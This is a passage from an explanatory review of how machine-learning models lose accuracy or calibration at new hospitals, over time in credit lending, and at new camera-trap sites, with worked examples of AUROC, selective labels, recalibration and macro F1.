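The new version outperformed the old one at every site. On the same patients, the old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Comparing the new version's 0.92 with the 0.63 from 2021 would exaggerate the improvement, because the later study used a different definition of sepsis and included people who only visited the emergency department.

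The sites also differed in ways that a single average would not show. Reaching the same sensitivity required a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital can't safely copy another's. Oregon had a lower AUROC than MetroHealth, but a larger share of its alerts were correct because sepsis was more than three times as common at Oregon.

The last column matters because, without a blood count, the model gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour. Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan, so an alert threshold that caught 60% of the remaining cases caught only about 42% of all cases.

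Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, show how much the result depends on what counts as a prediction. They ran the new version silently at three hospitals near Boston, without retraining it. They first counted one prediction per hospital stay, using the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients who developed sepsis and the highest score of the whole stay for all others. The AUROC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one.

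They then repeated the analysis for every hour of each stay, testing whether a high score in the past two hours predicted sepsis in the next eight. The average AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. It fell partly because this method compares patients at the same hour of their stay, so the model's AUROC no longer benefits from most sepsis beginning soon after arrival. The hourly figures are closer to what a nurse experiences, while the score per stay may suit a hospital that wants to put high-risk patients on a watch list.

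### X-rays and retinal photographs

Two older studies of medical images prompted much of the concern about new sites. The pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, described earlier, was a retrospective validation. Besides testing the model trained on two hospital systems, it made five comparisons of a model's performance at its home hospitals and at outside ones. Performance was significantly lower at the outside hospitals in three of the five. The researchers also trained a network to tell which hospital system an X-ray came from, and it was right more than 99.9% of the time. An image model could therefore easily identify the hospital system and use its pneumonia rate to make predictions.

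After Zech's work, DeGrave and colleagues found similar shortcuts in models for COVID-19. Newer architectures than Zech's have not removed the problem. In *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI*, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) trained four architectures, including a vision transformer, on the WILDS tumour slides. At the held-out hospital, the AUROC was 7% lower on average. Retraining on images with varied staining recovered up to 15% of the lost accuracy.

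*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System* (Beede et al., 2020) is an observational study of nurses in Thailand using a Google system that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. In earlier retrospective tests, the system's sensitivity and specificity had exceeded 90%. In the clinics, it rejected 21% of the first 1,838 images that nurses submitted as too poor to grade. Many clinics had no room they could darken, and slow internet connections delayed results. A test set that contains only gradable images doesn't measure these rejections, but a rejection could mean that the patient had to travel to a specialist in another town.

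*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk et al., 2022) reports a later prospective test of accuracy in 7,940 patients at nine Thai primary-care sites. The system detected 91% of the cases with sight-threatening disease, compared with 85% for the retina specialists who checked the images, and its specificity was about the same as theirs. The accuracy measured in retrospective tests therefore largely held up, and the early trouble in the clinics was mostly with getting usable images and prompt results.

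### How often performance falls

*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) gives the best-known estimate for medical imaging. It reviewed 86 algorithms that had been tested on outside data, and 70 of them (81%) performed worse on that data than on internal data. On a scale from 0 to 1, performance fell by at least 0.05 for 42 algorithms (49%) and by at least 0.10, a large drop, for 21 (24%).

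*AI Models Fail External Hypothermia Validation* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 28 studies of models that predict a dangerous fall in body temperature during surgery. The pooled C-index, which corresponds to the AUROC for yes-or-no outcomes, was 0.84 in the training data, 0.84 in internal validation and 0.76 in external validation. Yesil attributes the drop to overfitting, but differences between hospitals are a more likely explanation, because ordinary overfitting should also have lowered the internal validation score unless the internal tests were flawed.

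*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) compared Epic's own figures with 22 independent studies of its models. The table shows the AUROC for the five models tested in more than one study.

| What the model predicts | Epic's figure | Independent studies, pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 |
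| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Death, to guide end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The size of the gap varies widely, and some of it reflects the choice of patients. Two of the three studies of the end-of-life model included only people with cancer and found AUROCs of 0.71 and 0.73. The third included people aged 65 or older and found 0.82. The pooled sepsis figure combines 11 results, nine of them from Lyons and colleagues' 2023 study of one hospital network. Within that network, the same model's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The review's summary says no model exceeded 0.79, but this is true only of pooled results. In a single study, a model that predicts death in intensive care reached 0.89, close to Epic's 0.90.

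Epic replied in a statement quoted in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that most of these studies concerned its first-generation models and that hospitals can now adapt the sepsis model locally. The 2026 AUROC results for the second version support that reply, but false alerts remain common.

Many commercial products have no public record of a clinical performance study. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker et al., 2025) examined the public summaries of 903 devices authorised by the US regulator. The summaries reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices (56%), but described only 41 of those studies as prospective and 12 as randomised. Manufacturers may have done studies that the summaries omit, but hospitals can't use those results to assess a device if they don't have access to them.

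These base rates come only from published studies. Developers have little reason to publish a failed external test of their own model, which would make the drops in Yu's review too small. Independent researchers may be more eager to publish failures than successes of widely used products, which would bias reviews of commercial models the other way. Vendors' unpublished tests add to the uncertainty. In a passage quoted by McKnight's Senior Living, the Michigan researchers describe "an underbelly of confidential, non-peer-reviewed model performance documents". The net effect of these biases is unknown.

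### Nigeria and New York in 2026

*Asian AI models fail in Nigerian maternal care* (Yesil, 2026) describes a model that identifies high-risk pregnancies from age, blood pressure, blood glucose and similar measurements. Researchers trained it on public datasets from Asia and tested it on 382 records from three hospitals in south-western Nigeria. Its AUROC fell from 0.964 to 0.865.

An AUROC of 0.865 is still higher than any pooled figure for Epic's models. The more serious failure was in calibration, where the average gap between predicted and observed risk grew from 4.5 to 23.4 percentage points. At a threshold that correctly clears 80% of low-risk women, the model missed about 4% of high-risk women in the original data and about 25% in Nigeria. Simpler models and recalibration preserved performance better. Performance in Nigeria also depended on the training data, with an AUROC of 0.920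 for models trained on one public source and 0.816 for those trained on another.

The AUROC was only 0.581 among the third of women with the highest blood glucose. That group was so small that the 95% interval runs from 0.43 to 0.73, so the model could be useless or moderately good for them.

*AI Delirium Model Survives External Hospital Testing* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a JAMA Network Open study of a model that predicts delirium, or acute confusion, in patients aged 60 or older, partly from clinical notes. The model's AUROC was 0.94 at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where researchers developed it, and 0.91 when it ran live at Mount Sinai Morningside without retraining. Patients at the second hospital were older and differed in race, reasons for admission and rates of dementia. But both hospitals belong to one health system and their staff may write notes in similar ways, so this was an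 easier test than using the model in another country would be.

After the model went live at Morningside, the share of patients with detected delirium rose from 9% to 20%. Patients after the launch were slightly younger than those before, so age does not explain the rise. Staff may have found cases they used to miss. However, staff record delirium only when they look for it, and they used the alerts to decide where to look. The study did not show shorter stays or fewer complications.

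### Separating the causes

A lower score at a new hospital can have several causes, which call for different remedies. One is a different mix of patients. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) trained the second Epic model on local records and ran it silently at nine Massachusetts hospitals. The AUROC was 0.89 over all 198,494 visits but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. In two thirds of the visits, the patient went home from the emergency department, and most of those patients are easy to rank below someone with sepsis. A hospital that evaluated the same model only on admitted patients would report a much lower figure, even if its predictions were the same.

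Patient mix also changes between countries. *Early individualized risk prediction using clinical data for children* describes dengue models that researchers trained on children in Vietnam and tested in Thailand. The average AUROC was 11% lower for dengue shock, the most dangerous complication, and 17% lower for a broader outcome. A separate classifier could tell the two countries' patients apart with a C-index of 0.84, so the inputs differed, but that difference may not have caused the whole loss.

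Equipment and lighting affect image models most directly. When Kuhn and Buettner made modest changes to the brightness of a prize-winning melanoma classifier's test images, the share of melanomas it detected fell from 59% to 47%. Its AUROC fell by over 15% on photographs from other hospitals, but besides different lighting, those images had off-centre lesions and cluttered backgrounds.

Medical practice also differs between hospitals, which often affects a model's calibration more than its ranking of patients. *A clinical-deep learning model for prolonged length of stay* describes a model that predicts long hospital stays after surgery on the aorta. At a second hospital, the model still ranked patients well, but the odds of a long stay were roughly five times what it predicted. The paper suggests differences in care, referral and discharge policy as reasons. *Validation of a prediction model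 for postpartum hospital use in geographic contexts* reports that a model from New York City overestimated how many women in South Carolina and Florida would return to hospital after giving birth. The model ranked patients about as well as before, and changing one constant for each state corrected the predicted risks.

Practice can vary even within one hospital. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* tested which measurements were associated with sepsis in nine services of one hospital. In the emergency department, 95% of the measurements were associated with sepsis, compared with only 38% in intensive care. Some of this difference may be due to the number of patients in each service, because smaller groups yield fewer statistically significant results. Only lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack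 oxygen, was associated with sepsis in all nine services.

Label definitions can matter as much as any of these factors. Dutta and colleagues compared one model's scores for the same patients at the same hospitals with three standard definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.94 under the definition used for US hospital quality reports, 0.89 under the one used in most clinical research, and 0.85 under the one used for public-health surveillance. This 0.09 range is nearly as large as the drops that Yu and colleagues class as substantial, so researchers can't attribute a drop of that size to a change of hospital if they also changed the definition.

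Treatment can alter the outcome that a model predicts. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without help. If staff respond to the alerts and prevent 20 of those cases, only 20 of the 100 deteriorate. The share of correct alerts appears to fall from 40% to 20%, and the AUROC will usually fall too, because the alerts led to effective treatment.

Alerts can also bias the results in a model's favor. Wong and colleagues' 2026 study counts a case as sepsis only if a clinician ordered cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompts those orders, it can help turn a borderline patient into a recorded case of sepsis, which makes the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this, but found that the rate of recorded sepsis stayed close to its earlier level. Running a model silently, as in the Massachusetts and Boston-area studies, avoids both biases because staff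 can't react to scores they don't see.

### Lower scores and harm to patients

A drop in AUROC does not necessarily mean that a model is harmful, because AUROC does not measure how well doctors would have done without the model. In the Thai data, one of the dengue models had a false alarm rate of 13% for shock, compared with 47% for the World Health Organization's warning signs. But it missed 26% of shock cases, while the warning signs missed 6%. Whether that tradeoff is acceptable depends on how many children a clinic can keep under observation and how dangerous it is to send one home by mistake.

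Measuring harm or benefit directly requires data on patient outcomes with and without the model. Wong and colleagues' 2026 study was not designed to measure the effect on deaths, even though 95 health-care organisations were using the new version by August 2025. More than 100 others were still using the original.

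## Loan records and randomly approved loans

A lender can't observe whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid a loan, whereas a hospital that runs a model without acting on its predictions can later find out what happened to its patients. Outcomes that are known only for cases an earlier decision let through are called selective labels. Lenders also have to wait for outcomes, because a borrower can default years after taking out a loan. By the time enough loans have ended to test a model, the economy and the applicants may have changed.

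### Applicants whose repayment nobody sees

Lenders usually test a new credit model, or scorecard, on borrowers they approved in the past. Even a large test of this kind represents only approved applicants, while the scorecard will have to judge everyone who applies. The large performance drop in TableShift's home-equity task shows how much that difference can matter.

*Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) gives a small example in which the approved cases cannot show which of two models is more accurate. In lending terms, suppose a lender knows the outcomes for 25% of applicants, half of whom defaulted, and has no information that distinguishes one applicant from another. One model predicts that everyone will repay, and the other predicts that everyone will default. Each is wrong for half of the known cases. If all the hidden applicants would have repaid, the first model is wrong for 12.5% of all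 applicants and the second for 87.5%. If they would all have defaulted, these figures are reversed, but the lender's records are the same.

Such extremes are impossible if the lender's past decisions depended only on facts in its records, and if it approved at least some applicants of every kind. Approved and rejected applicants with the same recorded facts would then default at the same rate. But staff sometimes overrule a scorecard. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) mentions applicants whom staff reject because of a court judgment, even though the scorecard favoured them. If the judgment is not among the model's inputs, the rejected applicants are probably riskier than approved ones who look the same on paper. The lender can't tell how much riskier from its own data, because it doesn't know whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

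In Mansouri's method, the lender makes an intermediate assumption by setting a limit, Γ, on the factor by which the odds of default among hidden cases can differ from the odds among observed cases with the same recorded facts. Suppose a lender approved 40% of applicants of one kind, and 10% of those approved defaulted, or odds of 1 to 9. If Γ is 2, the odds among the rejected applicants are between 1 to 18 and 2 to 9, so their default rate is between 5.3% and 18.2%. The rate for all applicants of this kind is then between 7.2% and 14.9%. More data on approved loans wouldn't narrow that range. Γ, like the ceiling B on density ratios, has to come from outside knowledge.

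Observing more outcomes would reduce this ambiguity. In one experiment, Mansouri hid known loan outcomes and then revealed some of them, starting with those that were most uncertain and mattered most to the model's loss. Revealing about 16% of the hidden outcomes this way removed a median of 61% of the ambiguity about large losses, compared with 16% when the outcomes were chosen at random. However, a rejected applicant has no repayment record to reveal, except perhaps with another lender. To learn whether such applicants would repay, a lender has to give some of them loans.

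### A lender that approved loans at random

Data from Monedo, an online lender that made small loans in Spain, run from 2013 to 2019 and include 1,967 loans that it granted without scoring the applicants. Kozodoi and colleagues, some of whom worked for Monedo at the time, used these loans as a test set representing everyone who applied. Of these borrowers, 66% were bad risks, meaning that they fell behind on payments for at least three months in a row. Among the 39,579 borrowers whom Monedo had approved using a scorecard, 39% were bad risks.

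The researchers trained new scorecards on approved borrowers, estimated the scorecards' performance in several ways, and compared each estimate with the actual performance on the random sample. The table gives each method's typical error (root mean squared error) in estimating three measures. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of default and the outcome (1 for a default, 0 for a repayment). The last column gives the error in estimating the bad rate a lender would see if it approved only the 20% to 40% of applicants with the lowest predicted risk.

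| Evaluation method | Error in AUROC | Error in Brier score | Error in bad rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved borrowers only | 0.123 | 0.031 | 3.6 points |
| Reweighting | 0.128 | 0.035 | 3.2 points |
| Doubly robust estimation | – | 0.051 | 11.7 points |
| Bayesian evaluation | 0.011 | 0.007 | 1.3 points |

An error of 0.123 is large for a scorecard whose actual AUROC was about 0.80. Kozodoi and colleagues describe estimates from approved borrowers as too optimistic. One would expect this for the bad rate, which such estimates put at 1.4% in their simulations when it was actually 21%. AUROC could in principle be either overestimated or underestimated, because approved borrowers resemble one another and are harder to rank.

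Reweighting the approved borrowers to resemble all applicants hardly helped, probably because Monedo had almost never approved some kinds of applicant, leaving almost no borrowers to represent them. Doubly robust estimation, which combines such weights with predictions of the missing losses, did worse than ignoring the rejected applicants.

The Bayesian method that Kozodoi and colleagues propose fills in the missing outcomes by repeated guessing:

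1. Combine approved applicants, whose outcomes are known, with rejected applicants from the same period, in the proportions in which the lender approved and rejected people.
2. Give each rejected applicant a probability of default, such as the one from the scorecard that led to the rejection.
3. Use that probability to draw a random outcome for each rejected applicant.
4. Compute the performance measure for the new scorecard over everyone, treating the drawn outcomes as real.
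5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with fresh draws, and stop when the average result no longer changes noticeably.

Suppose a new scorecard would approve 100 applicants. The lender approved 60 of them in the past, and 6 defaulted. It rejected the other 40, and its old scorecard gave each of them a 30% probability of default. The draws will average 12 defaults among the 40, so the estimated bad rate for all 100 is 18%, compared with 10% for the 60 approved borrowers alone. If half of the 40 would have defaulted, the true rate is 26%. The Bayesian estimate is then 8 percentage points too low, and the estimate from approved borrowers is 16 points too low. In simulations, Kozodoi and colleagues also found that even badly distorted probabilities gave better estimates than ignoring the rejected applicants.

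The method still depends on the old scorecard's probabilities for people whose outcomes nobody observed. Its estimates were off by about 9 points on average in the main simulations, compared with 20 points for estimates based on approved borrowers alone. Monedo's approval process was fully automated, which favours the method because few rejections would have depended on unrecorded facts. When the researchers simulated staff overriding the scorecard, the method became less accurate but was still more accurate than the alternatives.

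Monedo's data contain 39,579 approved applications and 18,047 rejected ones, an approval rate of 69%, although it historically approved only 20% to 40% of applicants. If 69% of applicants had been approved and 39% of those were bad, the overall bad rate could not exceed 58%, even if every rejected applicant had defaulted. The random sample's bad rate was 66%. The data therefore probably leave out many rejected applicants, unless the random sample comes from a riskier period. A lender that used the same method with a similarly incomplete archive could get a misleading estimate.

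### What better evaluation is worth

Kozodoi and colleagues put a price on these errors by simulating a lender that chooses its approval rate to maximise profit. For a loan of amount A at interest rate i, with default rate PD and a share LGD of the debt lost on default, their formula for average profit simplifies to

A × (1 + i) × (1 − PD × LGD) − A.

In US statistics, the average loan is $375 and the average interest rate is 17.33%. At these averages, a lender that loses half the debt on each default breaks even at a default rate of 29.5%. At 23.9%, the actual bad rate of the ordinary scorecard, it earns about $12 per loan. Underestimating that rate by 3.6 percentage points would lead the lender to overestimate its profit by about $8 per loan.

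In the simulation, a lender that chose its approval rate using Bayesian evaluation earned $29.27 more per loan. The researchers describe this as a profit increase of about 8%, but $29.27 is 7.8% of the amount lent, not of the profit. They also report a maximum gain of 5.67 cents per dollar lent, or about $21 on a $375 loan, which conflicts with the $29.27 figure. The evidence that the method reduces evaluation error rests on real outcomes and is much stronger than any estimate of how much the method would earn.

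Using rejected applicants to train the scorecard helped less. Kozodoi and colleagues compared nine ways of doing so, and only four ranked better than ignoring these applicants. Treating all rejected applicants as defaulters lowered the AUROC from 0.798 to 0.668. The researchers' own method assigns outcomes only to rejected applicants who are not too different from approved ones and whose outcomes it can predict confidently. It raised the AUROC to 0.817 and cut the bad rate among the best applicants from 23.9% to 22.1%, which was worth $2.97 per loan in the simulation.

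Only the random sample allowed a fair comparison of these methods, and such samples are expensive. Under the same profit formula and assumed terms, lending to a population with a 66% bad rate loses about $80 per loan, or roughly $158,000 for 1,967 loans. A lender could reduce the cost by making the random loans smaller, or by approving the riskiest applicants less often and giving their outcomes more weight to compensate. The lender would still need some loans of every kind it wanted to learn about.

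### A good ranking that loses money

A random sample shows how a scorecard performs on applicants from one period, but the scorecard's performance can change over time. In Shoeibi and colleagues' audit of LendingClub loans, described earlier, models trained on 2013 loans ranked 2016 borrowers as well as before but underestimated how many would default.

The lender in the earlier example, with a high-risk and a low-risk bin, shows how this can cost money. Suppose it lends $1,000 to everyone in the low-risk bin, earning $60 on each loan that is repaid and losing $600 on each default. Out of 1,000 applicants, the bin at first contains 720 people who will repay and 40 who will default, so the profit is

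720 × $60 − 40 × $600 = $19,200.

Then defaults double, and the bin contains 640 people who will repay and 80 who will default. The result is

640 × $60 − 80 × $600 = −$9,600.

The AUROC hasn't changed, and the low-risk bin still contains the safest applicants. But the model predicts a default rate of 5.3% for them when the true rate is 11.1%, an error the lender would miss if it monitored only the AUROC. On these terms the lender breaks even at a default rate of 9.1%, so with accurate probabilities it would have stopped lending or charged at least $75.

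A measure that does react to the change can also be misread. The Brier score of the LendingClub models worsened from about 0.13 to between 0.17 and 0.18, mostly because the default rate rose. A forecaster who knew each year's default rate p and assigned it to every borrower would have a Brier score of p(1 − p), which is 0.132 at the 2013 default rate of 15.6% and 0.179 at the 2016 rate of 23.3%. That increase of 0.047 is close to the models' increase of 0.047 to 0.049. The worse Brier score therefore doesn't show that the models became worse at distinguishing borrowers who would default from those who would repay.

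Shoeibi and colleagues tested this more directly by training new models on 2016 loans. On the same held-out 2016 loans, these models had an AUROC only 0.008 to 0.016 higher than the models from 2013, so retraining would have improved the ranking very little. To find out how large a change this comparison could detect, they altered some of the 2016 outcomes according to a fixed rule. Even when they changed 9.2% of the outcomes, the effect was clear for only one of the three types of model, so a smaller change in the relation between borrowers' finances and default could have gone unnoticed.

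Models trained on debt-consolidation loans from 2013 also ranked credit-card loans from the same year about as well as they ranked debt-consolidation loans, although the credit-card loans had a lower default rate.

The rise in defaults may partly reflect which loans had finished. Suppose 15 of every 100 borrowers with three-year loans will eventually default, and that after two years 12 have defaulted and 34 others have repaid early. In data containing only these 46 finished loans, the default rate is 12/46, or 26%, although the borrowers haven't changed. The LendingClub data don't include each loan's length or when its status was recorded, so it's impossible to tell from them how much of the rise this effect explains.

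### Retraining when outcomes arrive late

Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, studied a longer period of LendingClub data, with 1.35 million loans from 2007 to 2018. They trained a model on loans issued before 2010 and compared four ways of maintaining it over the next nine years. Recalibration adjusts the predicted probabilities using the previous year's outcomes and leaves the ranking mostly unchanged. Retraining fits a new model to the previous three years of loans. The last policy in the table updates the model only when the inputs have changed enough, and chooses the update based partly on the model's recent performance.

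| Policy | Average AUROC | Average calibration error | Updates in nine years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.608 | 3.5 points | None |
| Yearly recalibration | 0.608 | 2.6 points | 9 recalibrations |
| Yearly retraining | 0.661 | 2.5 points | 9 retrainings |
| Updates when needed | 0.641 | 3.2 points | 1 retraining, 2 recalibrations |

Here retraining improved the AUROC by 0.053, several times the improvement that Shoeibi and colleagues measured. The results are compatible, because a model from before 2010 had to work for up to nine years and one from 2013 for only three. The older model was also trained on loans from the first two and a half years of a new lender's business, during a financial crisis. It may have performed poorly as much because those loans were few or unusual as because they were old.

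Recalibrating the model every year lowered its average calibration error, but its performance varied more from year to year than the unchanged model's did. Each recalibration corrects for the previous year's defaults, so it can shift the predicted probabilities in the wrong direction if conditions then reverse.

The policy of updating when needed costs roughly a quarter as much as yearly retraining, by the researchers' accounting. But they chose its thresholds by comparing results over the same nine years on which they report its performance, so it might do less well in a new period. They also measured stability over only nine yearly results, and the uncertainty intervals of the four policies overlap.

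A more basic problem, which affects every policy that uses recent outcomes, is that Rahman and Tabassum assume a lender knows all of one year's defaults before the next year begins. With three-year loans, a lender deciding in January 2016 would know the complete outcomes only of loans issued up to the start of 2013. A model retrained on finished loans would already be three years out of date, and one retrained on newer loans would have to treat many unfinished loans as good. Rahman and Tabassum acknowledge this delay as a limitation. They also use the same public collection of finished loans as the 2013–2016 audit, so their default rates for later years could be distorted in the same way.

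Other credit data show that ranking accuracy holds up through some economic shocks but not others. Credit researchers often report the Gini coefficient, which equals 2 × AUROC − 1, so 0 means chance and 1 means perfect ranking. According to *Credit Scores* (2024), which uses data from the credit bureau Experian, the Gini of a conventional US credit score stayed above 0.70 through the financial crisis, fell to about 0.69 in early 2011 and then recovered to 0.72. The dip in AUROC was from just over 0.85 to about 0.845.

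By contrast, *Enabling Machine Learning Algorithms for Credit Scoring* (2021), which uses more than five million records from a Polish credit bureau, reports a clear drop in every model's performance on a later period. On new cases from the original period, most models' Gini had changed by only about 0.001. The random forests did best in the original period but lost the most, and a different type of model came first in the later one, so a lender that had chosen by the original test would have picked the wrong model. The data run only from October 2017 to May 2019, so such a drop can happen without a recession.

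Lenders can try to prepare for a downturn by giving a model economic data as well as borrowers' records. Tan (2026), in *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring*, tested this on mortgages held by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that buy home loans from US lenders. The models were trained on loans made during the housing boom and then ranked loans from the crisis by default risk. Default rates differed sevenfold between the two groups. Adding two public economic series as ordinary inputs made the ranking worse. Using the same series to change how the model weighed a borrower's payment history improved the ranking, but only by 0.006 to 0.013 AUROC on the Freddie Mac loans.

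Tan's state-level test suggests that the gain came from making predicted risks comparable across loans from different periods. Recalibration can also do that, but only after the crisis has produced defaults to learn from. The gain was smaller for loans from 2020 and 2021, when lenders let many borrowers pause their payments. Those pauses changed what a recorded default meant, and an economic forecast alone would not correct for that change.

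### Home Credit's stability score

In 2024 the consumer lender Home Credit ran a competition on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests, that rewarded models for staying accurate over time. A presentation from the Erdős Institute gives the scoring formula:

score = mean(Gini) + 88 × min(0, a) − 0.5 × sd(residuals).

The organisers computed a Gini for each week of loan applications and fitted a straight line to the weekly values. The slope, a, is the change in Gini per week. If a is negative, the score falls by 88 times the weekly decline, but a positive slope adds nothing. The residuals are the differences between the weekly values and the line, so their standard deviation measures how much the model's Gini fluctuates around its trend.

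The table applies the formula to three invented models over 91 weeks.

| Weekly Gini | Mean | Penalty for decline | Penalty for variability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.600 | 0.600 | 0 | 0 | 0.600 |
| Falls steadily from 0.695 to 0.605 | 0.650 | 0.088 | 0 | 0.562 |
| Alternates between 0.63 and 0.67 | 0.650 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.640 |

The declining model ranks borrowers better than the constant one in each of these 91 weeks, yet it gets a lower score because the formula penalises its decline from a stronger start. A lender that expected the decline to continue might still prefer the constant model.

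A competitor could therefore cheat by making the declining model's early predictions worse until its Gini was 0.605 in every week. Its score would rise from 0.562 to 0.605, although it would rank borrowers worse in every week but the last. *Kaggle Home Credit 暂停评测 & 评分讨论* (Coggle数据科学, 2024), a Chinese summary of the competition's forum threads, describes this tactic of doing worse in the first half of the test period. *Creating a predictive models to assess the risk of mortgage clients* (Weights & Biases), a participant's account, confirms that competitors adjusted their predictions to cancel the penalty for decline.

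The tactic worked because competitors could treat the test period as a whole. A lender scoring this week's applicants doesn't know how well its model will do next year, so it can't adjust today's errors to level the trend. According to Coggle数据科学, the organisers paused scoring and announced that they would change the test data to resemble real use, in which a model can draw only on the past. They also invited new formulas that were easy to explain and had at most three adjustable numbers.

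One proposal subtracted 0.9 times the standard deviation of the weekly Gini from its mean. Of the two invented models, the constant one would score 0.600 and the declining one, whose standard deviation is 0.026, would score about 0.626. The declining model, which is better in every week, would therefore score higher. Another proposal also fitted lines to shorter stretches of the test period and penalised a decline in any of them, so a poor start would be less likely to mask a late drop.

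Tan later used the competition's stability score to test features that a neural network had learned from borrowers' histories. The features improved the score on weeks close to the training period, but their contribution to stability worsened on later weeks, which an outside party scored.

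## Wildlife models at new sites

Camera traps, which take pictures when they sense heat or movement, can produce millions of images in one survey, and sound recorders produce similar quantities of audio. Conservation groups therefore use models to identify the species. An ecologist can usually check a model's answer by looking at the photograph, but there are too many photographs to check them all.

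Those names are used in further calculations. An occupancy model estimates the probability that a species lives at a site, allowing for the chance that the survey missed it. According to *A comparison of statistical methods for deriving occupancy estimates*, conservationists use such estimates to track threatened populations and choose priority areas. Haucke, Harrell and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Review for AI-Assisted Biodiversity Surveys*, add that official guidance for the Red List of threatened species recognises occupancy models as a tool for assessing extinction risk. A single label can also matter. Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, points out that male roe deer and male fallow deer have different legal culling seasons in England and Wales, so a survey that confuses them is a poor basis for a cull. Poaching-risk maps help rangers decide where to patrol.

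A camera strapped to a tree photographs the same rocks and branches for months. If most of its animal pictures show bobcats, a model can reduce its training error by associating that background with bobcats. This shortcut also works on held-out pictures from the same camera, so it raises the model's score on an ordinary test. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026), which presents a detector for British mammals, warns that such models "tend to learn the cameras as much as the animals".

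### Familiar and new cameras

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) measured how much accuracy a model loses on photographs from a new camera. It used 57,868 photographs from 20 cameras in the American Southwest, with labels for 15 kinds of animal. The cameras were all in one region, so the species were much the same from camera to camera, but the backgrounds and lighting differed.

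The researchers picked nine cameras at random to serve as new locations and a tenth to help decide when to stop training. At the other ten, they trained on photographs from even-numbered days and tested on those from odd-numbered days. They alternated days so that both sets covered the same seasons, because an earlier split at a single date had introduced changes in vegetation and wildlife. The table gives the share of wrong answers on photographs with animals.

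| What the model classified | Familiar cameras | New cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photographs | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Photographs cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |
| Cropped photographs, most confident answer in each burst | 7.1% | 15.8% |

Cropping the pictures to the animal halved the error at new cameras and shrank the gap between new and familiar cameras from 22 points to 11. But the error at new cameras was still more than twice the error at familiar ones, so the background outside the crop can't fully explain the gap. A cropped picture still contains the camera's lighting and viewing angle, and some vegetation around the animal. People had also drawn the crops by hand, whereas a system in the field has to find the animal first.

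Detecting animals transferred to new cameras better than identifying their species. The detectors' mean average precision, a score for locating animals correctly, fell from about 77% at familiar cameras to 71% at new ones. When Beery and colleagues took the most confident detection from each burst of photos, the score was about 85% at both.

Training on more photographs from the same cameras improved the classifier only slightly. Its accuracy on cropped pictures from new cameras was 80.6% with a quarter of the training images, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. The original study was small, with only 20 cameras, but the problem has also appeared elsewhere. Fergus cites work by Schneider and colleagues on photographs from Canadian parks, where the best model's accuracy fell from 95.6% at the training locations to 68.7% at others.

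### Rare species and macro F1

The camera-trap part of WILDS is larger, with 203,029 photographs from 323 cameras in several countries. Koh and colleagues trained on photographs from 243 of the cameras, then tested on photographs taken by the same cameras on different days and on photographs from 48 new cameras. Average accuracy was 75.7% on the familiar cameras and fell only to 71.6% on the new ones.

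That average is misleading because about a third of the photographs contain no animal, and a few common species account for many of the others. A model can score well while failing on rare species, which are often the ones a survey most needs to find. Koh and colleagues therefore relied mainly on a different measure, macro F1. For each species, precision is the share of photographs given that label that really show the species, and recall is the share of photographs showing the species that receive the label. They combine into

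F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Macro F1 is the plain average of these scores, so a species with ten photographs counts as much as one with ten thousand.

Suppose a test has 980 photographs of impala and 20 of leopards. A model that always answers "impala" is 98% accurate. Its F1 is 0.99 for impala and 0 for leopards, so its macro F1 is 0.49. A second model finds 15 of the leopards and mistakes 15 impala for leopards. It also makes 20 errors and is 98% accurate, but its F1 for leopards is 0.60 and its macro F1 is 0.79.

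In WILDS, macro F1 fell from 47.0% at familiar cameras to 31.0% at new ones. Three training methods designed for such shifts did not clearly help, and the best reached 32.8%. Which cameras seem harder can also depend on the measure. On 32 other new cameras, which Koh and colleagues used to tune the model, macro F1 was higher than on the 48 test cameras, at 37.4%, but accuracy was lower, at 62.7%. One reason is that average accuracy depends partly on how many empty pictures a camera takes, for example when wind triggers it, and those 32 cameras took fewer.

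A weakness of macro F1 is that a few photographs can change it substantially. Miller and colleagues note that many species in the WILDS data have ten or fewer test images. In Fergus's test on British photographs, one model had a macro F1 of 0.78 when it had to name the exact species and 0.85 when a coarser name such as "squirrel" was enough. Each of the 14 species contributes a fourteenth of the score, so three pictures of red squirrels, all from one burst, accounted for nearly all of that difference.

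### A false difference between two sites

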